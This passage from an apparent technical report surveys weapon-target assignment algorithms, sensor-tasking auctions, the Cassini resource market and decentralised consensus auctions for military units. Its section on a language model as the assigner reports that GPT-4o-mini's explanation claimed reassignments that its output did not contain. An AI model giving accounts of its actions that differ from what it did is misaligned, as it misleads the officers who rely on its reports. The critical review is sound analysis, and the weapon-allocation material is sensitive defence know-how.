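Software can check every possible assignment only when the problem is small. If 20 weapons can each go to any of 20 targets, there are 20²⁰ assignments, or about 10²⁶. A computer checking a billion per second would need about three billion years.

Cleverer methods can skip most of those assignments, but no known method is fast in every case. Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the weapon-target assignment problem is NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of problems for which no such method is known. A fast method for one would give a fast method for all. If none exists, as most computer scientists believe, the time needed for the worst cases grows extremely quickly as weapons and targets are added. This was one of several reasons Hosein and Athans gave up hope of an efficient exact method for their missile-defence version.

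That forecast was too pessimistic for the standard problem, because the proof concerns the worst cases and many practical ones are easier. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* reports exact solutions with up to 80 weapons and 80 targets, and nearly optimal ones with 200 of each within a few seconds. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) describes software that took seconds to find exact solutions to problems that had previously taken hours, and that handled 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop. The software starts with a limited set of candidate choices and adds others only if they could improve the total.

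So a problem's size alone is no longer a good reason to accept an approximate assignment. A short deadline may be a good reason, because software that solved the test problems might not finish the next one before the launcher drives away. A cautious design would quickly calculate an assignment from marginal returns, then use an exact solver to improve it for as long as the commander can wait.

### Using a weapon now or keeping it

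The formula so far covers only the targets the force can see now. In the three-weapon example, C fires for a gain of just 1.0 because the formula ignores both the value of the weapon used and any future targets. That would be a poor use of C if it were a ship's last missile.

Suppose the battery has one rocket left, with an 80 per cent chance of destroying whatever it fires at. Firing at the launcher, worth 10 points, would remove 8 points on average. Intelligence officers think a target worth 30 may appear tonight, and firing at that would remove 24 on average. If q is the probability that the target appears, keeping the rocket is worth 24q, so the battery should wait if q is more than one in three.

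The formula can include this if the software sets the rocket's cost at 24q. When q is one half, the cost is 12, more than the 8 points to be gained, so the software keeps the rocket. This works for one rocket and one possible target. With many of each, the value of keeping a weapon depends on what else the force keeps, so the software has to plan several rounds together.

A simple way to save weapons is to fire some, see what they hit and then decide about the rest, which engineers call shoot-look-shoot. Hosein and Athans calculated its benefit for ten equally valuable sites, each attacked by ten missiles. The defender has 200 interceptors, each with a 60 per cent chance of destroying a missile, and any missile that gets through destroys its site.

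If the defender must fire everything at once, the best plan is to defend five sites and abandon the other five. Each missile heading for a defended site then faces four interceptors and has a 2.6 per cent chance of surviving them. A defended site survives only if all ten missiles aimed at it fail, which happens about 77 per cent of the time, so on average 3.9 sites survive. In the two-stage plan, the defender fires one interceptor at each of the 100 missiles, sees which are left and uses the remaining 100 interceptors against those. At least 7.1 sites survive on average, because the defender doesn't use more interceptors on missiles that the first shot has already destroyed.

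The order of the weapons matters too. With kill probabilities of 70 per cent in the first stage and 50 per cent in the second, at least 7.7 sites survived. With the two reversed, the figure was 6.9. These calculated results assume that the defender has time for a second round and can see correctly which missiles are still flying. The benefit would be smaller against fast missiles or convincing decoys.

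Other versions deal with targets that haven't appeared yet. Ahner and Parson's *Optimal Multi-stage Allocation of Weapons to Targets* considers a planner who knows the first group of targets but has only a probability distribution for the second. The software simulates possible second groups and gradually improves its estimate of what each weapon would be worth if kept. *Optimal Threshold Policy for Sequential Weapon Target Assignment* studies a bomber that meets targets one after another and learns after each shot whether it hit. The best policy sets a threshold for each target, and the bomber fires only if it has more weapons left than that number, which a commander could check by hand.

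Assigning weapons is harder in long campaigns. In *Missile Defense and Interceptor Allocation by Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, Bertsekas, Homer and colleagues considered missile attacks that arrive in waves over many days. For each wave, the defender decides how many interceptors to fire and how many to keep. Software could theoretically find the best policy by working backwards from the end of the war and valuing every possible combination of surviving sites, interceptors and enemy missiles, but there are far too many combinations. Bertsekas and his colleagues instead trained neural networks and simpler formulas on simulated battles to estimate those values.

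In tests on problems small enough to solve exactly, the trained methods did well on some, but on others a simple hand-written rule that protected the most valuable sites first did as well or better. The model also assumes that the defender knows how many missiles the enemy has left and that the enemy chooses its targets at random. A real enemy could send cheap missiles first to use up the interceptors, and a policy trained against random attacks might perform badly against that.

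The right policy also depends on the commander's goal. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026) distinguishes between clearing an attack as quickly as possible and neutralising every threat by a deadline. When several services contribute weapons, they have to agree on how far ahead to plan. Otherwise, the unit with the shortest planning horizon will tend to bid most readily and run out of weapons first.

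### A language model as the assigner

All these methods require someone to turn priorities into numbers before the software can start. In November 2025, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) of the German Aerospace Center tested whether a large language model could assign weapons to targets from a description of the situation, without a formula that weighs one factor against another. In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, they tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in one simulated scenario where ten interceptors defended three sites against ten incoming targets.

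The Hungarian method, a standard solver that finds the best one-to-one matching without bids, made the first assignment. At regular intervals after that, a program sent the language model the distances, closing speeds, times to impact, threat levels, site priorities and previous assignment. The model had instructions to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better, and to reply with a row of ten target numbers. The program checked each reply and queried the model again if the format was wrong. After repeated errors, a standard solver took over. Each query took one to two seconds.

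The interceptors stopped all ten targets within 290 simulated seconds, before any reached a protected zone. Autenrieb and Ostermann say an auction method performed comparably to the Hungarian method and a more flexible exact solver in this scenario, but they give no figures. They also don't report how often the program had to ask again or hand over to a solver.

The scenario was also too easy to show whether the model's judgement helped. The targets didn't manoeuvre, each interceptor had one target, and the assignment included no kill probabilities, so the hard part of the weapon-target assignment problem was missing. The model started from a solver's answer and had instructions to change it as little as possible. A program that copied the previous assignment might have done as well, and the researchers don't report trying one. The study's sample reply comes with an explanation that the model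 reassigned interceptors 4 and 8, but its row of numbers is identical to the previous assignment. An officer who read only the explanation would think the plan had changed.

Somebody still had to supply the threat levels and the site priorities, which were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 for the three sites. The method no longer used an explicit formula to weigh these figures against distance and speed. That saves some work in setting up the system, but makes it harder to find out why one site got more protection than another.

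Language models may also struggle with larger problems. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026) tested two of them on a different task, dividing a limited supply of power. Both gave valid and nearly optimal answers on small problems. In one test with a single attempt, one model gave a valid answer only about half the time at a problem size of 90. The other gave valid answers more than half the time up to a size of 170 and more than a third of the time up to 400. Dividing power is mathematically easier than weapon-target assignment, which Bertsimas and Paskov's solver handled with thousands of weapons.

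More recent models are much more capable than GPT-4o-mini, and a model that can write and run code could call a solver instead of generating the answer directly. Autenrieb and Ostermann propose combining the two approaches as a next step. For example, a language model could turn a commander's written priorities into target values and limits. Officers could inspect these before a conventional solver made the assignment.

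## How sensing tasks are bid for

Before the battery can fire at the launcher, a sensor has to find the launcher and keep following it. Bidding can assign that work too, but the bids differ from those for weapons because several users can share the information a sensor produces. The army unit, the ship and an intelligence staff can all use the same satellite picture, whereas a rocket fired at the launcher can't also hit the radar.

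A sensor's value also depends on which other sensors are observing the same target. Radars often measure distance more precisely than direction, so one radar might place the launcher somewhere in a strip 20 metres by 200. A second radar, looking from the side, gives another such strip, and the two cross in a square 20 metres wide. If the rocket needs a position that precise, both radars are needed. A second camera on the same hill as the first, by contrast, adds little because it shows mostly the same view.

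### What an observation is worth

A common way to value an observation is by how much it should reduce uncertainty, which engineers measure as entropy. If p is the probability that the launcher is in a certain wood, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is one half and zero when the answer is certain.

Suppose p is one half, and a drone's camera gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the launcher is there. Its report moves p to 0.9 or 0.1. Either way, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the look is worth 0.53 bits. A second, independent look would lower the expected entropy to 0.26 bits, so it is worth only 0.21 more. In 18 per cent of cases the two reports disagree, and the army unit's p returns to one half.

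Bits don't show whether the information matters. If the army unit would shell the wood whatever the drone reported, the look is worth nothing to it. Ostwald and Lesser (2004), in *Combinatorial Auctions for Resource Allocation in a Distributed Sensor Network*, therefore valued an observation by how much it improves a decision. They worked on a network of weather radars whose software has to judge whether rainfall is low, medium or high. A correct judgement scores 20 points, and judging heavy rain to be light scores −20. Without a reading, the software assumes medium rain. One radar's reading is right 82 per cent of the time, which gives these average scores:

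| Actual rain | Score without radar | Score with radar | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 1 | 16.5 | 15.5 |
| Medium | 20 | 15.6 | −4.4 |
| High | −10 | 13.7 | 23.7 |

If the three rain levels are equally likely, the radar adds about 11.6 points, close to the 11.46 that the researchers' software calculated. When the rain is medium, the radar lowers the score on average, because medium rain was already the assumption and the radar's reading is sometimes wrong.

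Using three radars instead of one raised the value from 11.46 to 14.38, a gain of 25%. With noisier readings, it rose from 5.42 to 8.02, a gain of 48%. But the software valued two radars watching the same rain at 10.68, less than one radar alone, which looks wrong. Extra information shouldn't lower the average score of somebody who uses it well, so the software probably handled conflicting readings badly. A bidder that relied on this number would turn down a useful second radar.

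Ostwald and Lesser also changed the auction, which ordinarily sells each item to one buyer, so that requesters could share a radar. Two bids conflict only if they require the same radar in different settings. A radar tuned for rain was worth 11.46 points to the rain task. A compromise setting was worth 9.45 points to the rain task and 9.45 to a hail task, or 18.9 in total. If only one radar is free, the compromise is better overall, although neither requester would choose it for itself.

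### Bidding on bundles

Now suppose that the army unit needs a distant radar and a radio channel to carry its measurements. Without the channel, the measurements never arrive. Without the radar, the channel has nothing to carry. Cramton, Shoham and Steinberg (2005), in *Introduction to Combinatorial Auctions*, compare such items to a left and a right shoe. A combinatorial auction lets bidders bid on a bundle of items, as the army unit does here:

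| Bidder | Items | Bid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Army unit | Radar and channel | 10 |
| Ship | Channel | 6 |
| Air base with its own cable to the radar | Radar | 3 |

In two separate auctions, the army unit would have to guess how to divide its 10 points. If it bid 5 for each item, it would win the radar, but the ship would outbid it for the channel and it couldn't receive the radar's measurements. If it can bid for both items as a bundle, its bid of 10 beats the other two, which add up to 9. But if the air base raised its bid from 3 to 5, the two smaller bids would win with a total of 11. To judge any bid, the auctioneer has to consider how the others fit together.

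The winner determination problem is to choose the set of bids with the highest total without selling any item twice. Like weapon-target assignment, it is NP-complete, but it is harder to approximate. Cramton and colleagues explain that no fast method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best total for every set of bids, unless NP-complete problems have a fast solution.

Software has solved auctions with hundreds of thousands of bids and tens of thousands of items, but it is hard to predict how long a given auction will take. Avasarala, Mullen and Hall (2009) note in *A Market-based Approach to Sensor Management* that an auction with 1,000 bids and 100 items could take anywhere from a thousandth of a second to 83 minutes, depending on the pattern of the bids.

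Bidders also need a way to submit alternative bids. An army unit may want either an infrared camera alone or the camera and a radar together, but not both bundles. The usual method is to add the same imaginary item to both bids. The auctioneer can sell that item only once, so at most one of the bids can win.

### A market for sensor time

The fullest design for a military sensor market is the "market architecture for sensor management" that Avasarala, Mullen and colleagues proposed in *MASM* (2005). A 2009 paper, partly funded by the US Army Research Laboratory, explained how it worked.

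A program called the sensor manager runs the auction. The buyers are people or programs with tasks to complete, such as following a drone. A mission manager gives each buyer a budget based on how important its tasks are. Sensors sell their time, and communication channels sell bandwidth.

Standard auctions did not suit sensing tasks, partly because a buyer wants a result, such as a drone's position to a given accuracy, while a seller, such as a radar, offers a slot in its schedule. To bid directly for slots, every buyer would need to know how each sensor performs and put a value on every combination. Most tasks also last for many rounds. Buying all the rounds in advance makes the calculation enormous, and bidding again in every round takes too many messages.

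In MASM, the buyer states the result it wants and a price, and this bid stays active until the task is finished or the buyer withdraws it. In each round, the sensor manager converts it into bids for bundles of sensors and channels. It measures progress by the number of readings that a standard sensor would still need:

bid for a bundle = task price × (share of task completed with the bundle − share completed with no observation)

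Suppose a buyer offers 50 points for tracking a drone, a task that needs 10 standard readings. The drone keeps moving, so a round with no observation would raise the need to 11, an increase of 10 per cent. Using a radar and a channel together would cut it to 7, a decrease of 30 per cent. The buyer's bid for that bundle is based on the difference between the two outcomes, so it is 50 × (0.3 + 0.1), or 20 points.

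These bids decide who gets the sensors, but the buyer doesn't pay them. When the task is finished, it pays the prices of the resources it used, up to the price it offered, a rule that can reward buyers who exaggerate. Every resource starts with a price of zero, which then changes after each round:

new price = old price + 0.005 × (rate of use − sustainable rate)

The price can't fall below zero. It rises when a sensor uses power too fast for its battery to last. A sensor that has used 40 of its 100 units of battery power in the first 100 of 500 rounds, for example, has averaged 0.4 units a round, but it can average only 0.15 over the remaining 400. When the only tasks were searches, which were worth less than tracking, many sensors stayed idle, which saved power for more valuable tasks that might appear later.

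Avasarala, Mullen and Hall tested the market in a simulation with five software buyers, ten moving targets and eight sensors 100 kilometres away. A buyer could attack once a target's position was known to within about 1.5 metres with 99 per cent confidence, and the simulation had no step for human approval. They compared the market with a system that assigned sensors wherever they would yield the most information, with extra weight for important tasks. They tried many weights for that system and used the best ones.

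Using the market led to more destroyed targets than the rival method on average over 100 runs, both when energy use was unrestricted and when batteries were limited. The result with unrestricted energy is more convincing, because the rival method had no way to save power when batteries were limited.

The researchers explained how valuing observations in bits of information can lead to poor schedules. If one sensor has two equally uncertain targets, a look at the first makes a look at the second more informative, so the sensor switches. The first target is then the more uncertain one, and the sensor switches back. In a small demonstration, the sensor kept alternating and located neither target well enough for an attack, while a scheduler that counted progress towards a finished track succeeded. The researchers acknowledged that the demonstration favoured their approach, because the scheduler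 that succeeded could plan several looks at once.

They also tested separate features of the market:

| Feature | Measure | With the feature | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adjusting prices | Rounds in which messages took too long to send | 5 of 500 | 124 of 500 |
| Adjusting prices | Sensor batteries | Lasted to the end | Empty after round 250 |
| Tripling the bid for urgent targets | Average time to track a target | 7.1 rounds | 15.3 rounds for all targets |

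The figures for price adjustment come from single sample runs. The software could find the best set of winners among 10,000 bundle bids within 10 seconds on a computer of the time. An approximate version could handle 50,000 bids and come within 2 per cent of the best total.

The sensors, targets and buyers were all simulated, and the researchers were still working on a version with real sensor data. The design also needs a central auctioneer, so the researchers considered it unsuitable for networks of hundreds of thousands of tiny sensors, which would use most of their power sending messages to the auctioneer.

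### Radars that bid twice

A more recent study, *Tracking multiple targets with multiple radars using Distributed Auctions* (Larrenie, Buron and Barbaresco, 2023), uses no auctioneer. It simulates radars that divide targets among themselves using the consensus-based bundle algorithm, in which bidders exchange messages until they agree who has won. Two of the three researchers worked at the defence company Thales.

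Each radar has limited tracking time and bids in two stages. The first stage aims to cover as many targets as possible, and in it each radar bids to be the main radar for a target. If it has time left, it bids in the second stage to support another radar's track. The main radar's winning bid includes the ellipse where it expects the target to be. A radar that could support the track calculates how much its own ellipse would overlap with that one, and uses this to work out how far it could narrow down the target's position. A radar gives up support work if it needs the time to become the main radar for another target.

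The two stages avoid a full auction of bundles, which would have to consider every pair of radars for every target. The drawback is that priorities are fixed. When a radar's time is limited, assigning a first radar to a harmless drone always comes before assigning a second to a very dangerous missile. The method also allows no more than two radars per target.

Larrenie and colleagues compared the auction with a central solver in five types of scenario, from 5 radars with 10 targets to 8 radars with 30, and averaged ten runs of each. When the radars had time to spare, the auction did about as well as the solver or slightly better, and used less radar time. Although the solver searches more thoroughly, it planned afresh at every step and considered only that step, so it often moved radars from one target to another. The auction kept more radars on the same targets, which improves position estimates.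 With many overloaded radars, the solver did better and covered more targets.

The auction also runs continuously, and the situation may change before the radars reach agreement. Averages can hide this flaw. If a target between two radars becomes more threatening, both may track it, which wastes some time. If it becomes less threatening, each radar may treat the other's bid as better, so that neither tracks the target.

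### Markets for watching space and the ground

*Coordinated Space Domain Awareness as an Optimized Commodity Market*, a 2023 paper by Wozniak, Riabova and Hijazi from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes a market designed to track satellites and debris. Unlike the radar study, it deals with sensor owners who have their own interests. The participants own telescopes or other sensors, join voluntarily, and put their own research first.

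At each step, an owner can use a sensor for itself or sell the right to choose what that sensor observes. A coordination authority, which owns no sensors, collects the value each owner places on each possible observation, then sets the prices. It can also buy observations of neglected objects that might cause a collision. In the paper's example, three owners have six sensors and can observe seven objects. The first owner sells time on one sensor to the second and buys time on the second owner's only sensor. The third owner keeps one sensor for itself, sells time on another to the second owner, and sells time on its last sensor to the authority.

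This arrangement resembles relations between armed services more closely than a market run by one commander does. An owner can keep its priorities from the other owners, but it has to trust the authority with them. The method doesn't fully determine the price of a trade. If an observation is worth 8 points to the buyer, many prices up to 8 lead to the same observation, and the solver tends to pick either zero or the most the buyer can pay. The Navy would soon stop lending its radars at a price of zero. Wozniak and colleagues call the choice of extreme prices a questionable policy and include a mechanism for fairer ones.

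Several newer studies concern large groups of satellites. In the simulations in *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026), an auction without a central controller covered about as many targets as central scheduling. Bids rose from round to round, as expected in an auction, but the overall score barely improved, so the later rounds added messages with little benefit.

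*Task-Driven Three-Layer Distributed Scheduling for Emergency Earth Observation in Large Low-Earth-Orbit Constellations* (2026) uses the contract net within clusters of satellites. One satellite in each cluster collects the others' observation plans and repeatedly accepts the plan that adds the most to those already accepted. If a plan covers five areas and accepted plans already cover three of them, it counts as covering only two. This rule discourages duplicate observations, but it would also undervalue a second observation that confirmed an uncertain first one.

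Sensors can also be assigned without bidding. *VISTA* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to produce a policy that assigns them directly. The policy is meant to account for how an observation now affects uncertainty later, which a round-by-round auction tends to neglect.

In commercial markets, buyers can save money when one observation is useful to several of them. *Task Allocation in Customer-led Two-sided Markets with Satellite Constellation Services* (2025) models customers who group together to buy observations from teams of satellite companies. In its case study, customers' payments fell by 23 per cent while the companies' revenues increased 6.7-fold.

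### The Cassini resource exchange

NASA ran a real market of this kind for the Cassini mission to Saturn, which launched in 1997 with 18 scientific instruments on two spacecraft. The instruments' builders competed for mass, electrical power, data rate and money, and the market let them trade these resources rather than time to use the instruments.

Normally a manager holds back a reserve and gives it to teams that run into trouble. The economist Robin Hanson (1999), who managed the Cassini market as a doctoral student, explained that this rewards the teams that seem most desperate. Matson (2010), the mission's project scientist, describes the same problem in *Cassini Free Market Resource Allocation*. Teams hid leftover resources so nobody could take them, and those that declared a crisis early did better than those that struggled on.

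The Cassini project instead handed out its whole reserve, about 15 per cent, at the start. Any team that delivered its instrument on time and within its limits was guaranteed a place on the spacecraft. Teams could then trade through an electronic exchange. *Bidding Your Way to the Launch Pad* (Wessen and Porter, 2013) gives an example in which one team passes mass to a second, which passes money to a third, which passes power back to the first. A broker and software helped arrange such trades. Three senior managers could veto a trade, but teams couldn't appeal against a trade they had made.

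All 18 instruments flew. *Optimization of Space System Development Resources* (2011) reports that their total cost grew by 0.9 per cent during development and their mass fell by 7 per cent. By comparison, *On Coming In Under Budget and On Performance* found that the instruments for 26 NASA science missions cost an average of 74 per cent more than their initial allocation. Terra, an Earth-observing satellite, used a similar exchange and also had almost no growth in cost or mass.

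Two successes are encouraging but can't show how much the trading contributed. Before the Cassini market opened, experts reviewed whether each team could deliver, and the teams negotiated contracts. Costs might have stayed under control even without trading, because teams were guaranteed a flight and had no reserve to appeal to. Most of the detailed accounts also come from people who ran or promoted the exchange.

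Cassini's teams didn't need a common measure of value, which military marketplaces lack. A team that swapped kilograms for watts only had to know what each was worth to its own instrument. Services could barter the same way, trading an hour of radar time for an hour of satellite time. Cassini's spare mass was worthless after launch, and idle radar time can't be saved either, so a radar's owner has a good reason to trade it. But Cassini's teams had years to find partners. An army unit with a launcher in view has far less time, and it may have nothing that the ship's crew wants.

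Bidding with tokens, an artificial currency, doesn't require such a match. In a design by Ledyard, Porter and Wessen, NASA offices would receive token budgets and bid for space on the Shuttle. In controlled experiments, the system tended to allocate resources more efficiently. Someone still has to decide how many tokens each office gets. Wessen and Porter suggest equal shares, or shares based on past budgets or past use, and argue that deciding this once is easier than resolving every later conflict.

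Markets for observing time itself made less progress. *A market-based conflict resolution approach for satellite mission planning* (Hilland, Wessen and colleagues, 2001) develops one for a radar satellite and compares it with other methods, including planning by a human expert. Another market, proposed in 1991, would have allocated time on the antennas of NASA's Deep Space Network, which communicate with distant spacecraft. Missions had requested more antenna hours than were available. The proposal was never approved to move beyond experiments, according to Wessen's *Market-Based Systems for Solving Space Exploration Resource Allocation Problems*. Wessen and Porter recall that people could see how the antenna market might work but thought the consequences of a failure would be too great.

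## Bidding without a central auctioneer

In the weapon and sensor auctions run by a central program, nobody receives an assignment if a missile destroys the computer that collects the bids or a jammer cuts its radio links, even if every weapon still works. Designers have therefore looked for ways for the bidders to agree on the winners among themselves.

### What the centre costs and what it provides

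A central node is a single point of failure and a bottleneck, as Mammadov and colleagues argue in their work for Australia's defence science agency. Units still have to send it what they see, and in a war each transmission can reveal the sender's position. *New algorithms for multi-robot systems in low communication situations*, from the University of Maryland's Clark School, says that units can barely communicate when they are stealthy and already in the field, or when an enemy is jamming them.

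Bidding without a central auctioneer can require more communication than bidding with one. With 15 units, a central program receives 15 reports and sends back 15 orders. If every unit must hear directly from every other unit, there are 210 deliveries. A distributed auction reduces the risk that an enemy will detect the force's transmissions only if it needs few exchanges, or if units communicate only with near neighbours over low-power links.

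A central auctioneer receives all the bids, so it can search for combinations that no single bidder would propose. In the simulated radar network described earlier, the central solver covered more targets than the auction when many radars were overloaded. A central program also holds one authoritative copy of the plan. Without it, every unit keeps its own copy and the copies can differ, so a commander has no single place to check the plan before anyone fires.

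### Agreeing on a winner

The standard method comes from Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. Their simpler algorithm, the consensus-based auction algorithm, gives each bidder at most one task. Every bidder keeps a table of the highest bid it has received for each task and the name of whoever made it. The auction then repeats four steps:

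1. A bidder without a task looks for the task on which it scores best, leaving out any for which the table already shows a higher bid, and enters its own bid.
2. It sends its table to its neighbours, meaning the units it can reach directly.
3. It compares the tables it receives with its own and keeps the highest bid for each task. A fixed rule breaks ties.
4. If another unit now has the highest bid for its task, it gives up the task and returns to the first step.

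The second and third steps are the consensus phase. They can be run on the earlier example, in which the jet scores 8 on the launcher, the ship scores 7 on the launcher, 3 on the radar and 1 on the depot, and the battery scores 5 on the launcher or the radar. Suppose the battery bids for the radar, and the jet and the ship can each reach the battery by radio but not each other. The three tables then show these winners for the launcher:

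| | Jet's table | Battery's table | Ship's table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the first bids | Jet, 8 | Nobody | Ship, 7 |
| After one exchange | Jet, 8 | Jet, 8 | Ship, 7 |
| After two exchanges | Jet, 8 | Jet, 8 | Jet, 8 |

The ship now gives up the launcher. Its score of 3 for the radar is lower than the battery's 5, so it takes the depot, for a score of 1. The total is 14, compared with 18 in Bertsekas's price auction, because here the highest score wins and the jet never moves to the radar. But the units agree after a few exchanges, with no risk of a price war.

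After one exchange, the jet's table still shows the jet as the winner, and the ship's table shows the ship. If both fired then, two weapons would go to the launcher and none to the depot. The units therefore have to wait until they agree on the winners, and the wait grows with the number of radio links between the two most distant bidders.

Choi and colleagues proved that the bidders will reach an assignment without conflicts if the scores meet certain conditions. This works even when units have different pictures of the battlefield, because they only have to agree on the bids. The assignment can still be a poor one, because a ship with an outdated position for the launcher can win with a bid that is too high.

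### Bundles of tasks and the guarantee of half

The second algorithm in the 2009 paper, the consensus-based bundle algorithm, lets a bidder take several tasks. The bidder builds an ordered list by repeatedly adding whichever task would raise its total score the most, and it bids the amount of that increase for each task. It then compares bids with its neighbours as before.

In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, Lott and Honary (2026) explain that a bidder that is outbid on one task also gives up every later task on its list. Suppose the jet plans to strike the radar, then the launcher, then the depot. If it loses the radar, it will approach the launcher from a different place, at a different time and with a different amount of fuel, so its bids for the launcher and the depot are out of date.

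The algorithm guarantees at least half the best possible total, as Larrenie and colleagues note in their radar study. For example, suppose each bidder takes one task. The jet would score 10 on the launcher and 9 on the radar, while the ship would score 9 on the launcher and nothing on the radar. The jet takes the launcher, which leaves the ship with nothing useful and gives a total of 10. The best plan sends the jet to the radar and the ship to the launcher, for a total of 18.

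Each award rules out at most two awards in the best plan, one because the bidder is now busy and the other because the task is taken. Neither is worth more than the award that displaced it, since the highest bid goes first. The bidding therefore achieves at least half the value of the best plan, and often more, as with the 14 out of 18 above.

With bundles, the guarantee also requires diminishing marginal gain, which means a task never becomes more valuable to a bidder because of the other tasks on its list. Military tasks often break this condition. If the launcher and the radar are a kilometre apart, a jet already flying to one can strike the other with little extra effort. Defending the air base against two missiles also breaks it, because the first interceptor is worthless without the second.

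Designers can adjust the scores to meet this requirement. Larrenie and colleagues divided a target's value by the number of targets on the radar's list, so that a fifth target counts for a fifth of its value. The guarantee then applies to the adjusted scores. A radar with time to spare might lose a target to another radar that tracks it less well, because the second radar has a shorter list.

The original bundle algorithm also requires all the units to bid and compare bids in step. That is hard to enforce when no central unit controls the timing, according to *Decentralized task allocation for dynamic environments* (2012), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The thesis introduced an asynchronous version in which each unit bids and reads messages at its own pace. Time stamps show which of two conflicting reports is newer.

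### Several weapons on one target

Both consensus-based algorithms assign each target to only one bidder, which is a serious limit when a single rocket may miss. Mammadov and colleagues' Distributed Marginal Return algorithm allows several weapons per target. Each unit starts a round by listing every change it could make with one of its own weapons, such as assigning it, moving it to another target or withdrawing it. It leaves out any change that would make the total worse and ranks the rest by marginal return.

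The units then send one another their complete lists. Each unit merges the lists, accepts the bid with the largest gain and deletes every bid that conflicts with it. Two bids conflict if they use the same weapon or change which weapons are assigned to the same target. The unit repeats this process with the remaining bids until the merged list is empty. All the units start from the same merged list and follow the same rule, so they arrive at the same assignment without a vote.

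In the earlier example with weapons A, B and C, target 1 is worth 10 points and target 2 is worth 6. If a different unit owns each weapon, the first merged list looks like this:

| Bid | Gain | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A on target 1 | 8 | Accepted |
| B on target 1 | 6 | Deleted (same target) |
| C on target 1 | 5 | Deleted (same target) |
| A on target 2 | 4.2 | Deleted (same weapon) |
| B on target 2 | 3 | Accepted |
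| C on target 2 | 1.2 | Deleted (same target) |

The two accepted gains add up to 11, and the value expected to survive falls by the same amount, from 16 to 5. The amounts match because the expected surviving value is a sum with a separate term for each target. A's bid changes only the term for target 1 and B's only the term for target 2, so neither affects the other's gain. If A and B had both gone to target 1, their bids would have added up to 14, but the target is worth only 10 and the real gain would have been 9.2.

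In the second round, only C has a useful bid to make, and it joins A on target 1. In the third round all the lists are empty, so the auction stops. It reaches the same assignment as the simple central rule and misses the same swap of A and B. Mammadov and colleagues acknowledge that their method stops when no change to a single weapon's assignment would help.

### What the tests of this method showed

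Mammadov and colleagues generated 100 random problems with up to 30 targets, 15 units and 10 weapons per unit. They compared their method with the consensus-based auction algorithm and with GRAPE, a game-theory method that accepts a change from only one unit at a time. In most cases, the other two methods needed three to six rounds of communication to approach the result that theirs reached in one. In a second set of 100 problems, with at most five targets and nine weapons, their method came very close to the best possible answer within two rounds.

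The comparison with the consensus-based algorithm was uneven because that algorithm could send only one weapon to each target. With 150 weapons and five targets, it would leave 145 weapons unused. The researchers acknowledge this disadvantage. GRAPE can send several weapons to the same target, so beating it is better evidence than beating the consensus-based algorithm.

The new method's lead after the first round probably comes from its longer messages. The limit of one weapon per target doesn't explain the lead, because the new method also adds at most one weapon to each target per round. When it accepts a bid for a target, it deletes all the others for that target. Under the new method, a unit with 10 weapons and 30 targets may send a list of 300 bids, and 15 such units may send 4,500 between them, while the consensus-based algorithm sends one winning bid per target. The researchers counted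 rounds, not the amount of data, although a longer transmission takes more of a weak link's capacity and gives an enemy more time to locate the sender.

In each round, a unit also can't start merging until it has lists from all the others, and the published version of the algorithm assumes a direct link between every pair of units. If the ship sinks before sending its list, the jet and the battery wait for it. They could agree to stop waiting after a few seconds, but then the ship's last message might reach only the jet, and the two would merge different lists and get different assignments. The design assumes that no unit knows how many others there are, so a unit can't tell whether it has received every list.

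The published tests don't include lost messages or destroyed units. This is a large gap for a method whose main purpose is to work when communication is poor.

Mammadov and colleagues also say the method keeps each unit's capabilities confidential. However, every bid contains the weapon's kill probability and cost, and a unit's list covers every target where the weapon would help. Anyone who can read the first round's messages can build a table of how well each weapon works against each target. Deleting those two fields would not fully hide this information, because a bid of 8 on a target known to be worth 10 reveals an 80 per cent kill probability if the weapon costs nothing to use. ACK's marketplace would also show a chance of success, but only for the task the requester had posted.

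The tests used random numbers as kill probabilities and gave the simulated units the exact values. They therefore measured how quickly units agree on a good plan when their estimates are perfect. In the three-weapon example, an error of 0.05 in one estimate was enough to change which plan was better.

The researchers found the exact answers by checking every possible assignment, which limited them to tiny problems. The exact solvers described earlier could probably have handled the larger ones, and would have shown how much value is lost by removing the central auctioneer with 150 weapons.

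### When messages go missing

Rantanen, Mastronarde and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Decentralized Task Allocation in Lossy Networks* that most methods for coordinating robots assume perfect communication. They then tested the asynchronous bundle algorithm on more realistic wireless networks. The two errors that matter most are two units taking the same task and every unit leaving a task to another.

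Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge (2020), in *Auctions for multi-robot task allocation in communication limited environments*, studied how these errors arise. Working at the US Naval Research Laboratory, they compared six auctions in simulation, with links that ranged from perfect to useless, and also ran experiments on real four-rotor drones. Their auctions did have an auctioneer, which could also do tasks. If a bidder received an award but its acknowledgement got lost, the auctioneer treated the task as unassigned and did it too.

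The rules for confirming an award affect which error is more likely. Suppose each message has an 80 per cent chance of arriving. If the battery fires as soon as it receives the award, and the auctioneer sends another weapon when it gets no acknowledgement, the chance of a double strike is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 per cent. The battery could instead wait until the auctioneer confirms the acknowledgement. That prevents the double strike but leaves a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 chance, about 13 per cent, that the auctioneer counts the launcher as dealt with while the battery is still waiting. Further confirmations reduce the chance of a mismatch but can't eliminate it, because the last message can always be lost.

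A designer has to decide whether it is worse for two units to do the same task or for none to do it. Duplication is usually the safer choice for sensing, because taking a second photograph of a road takes little effort. A duplicate strike may use up a ship's last missile, and if the target is near civilians, it may also add to the harm.

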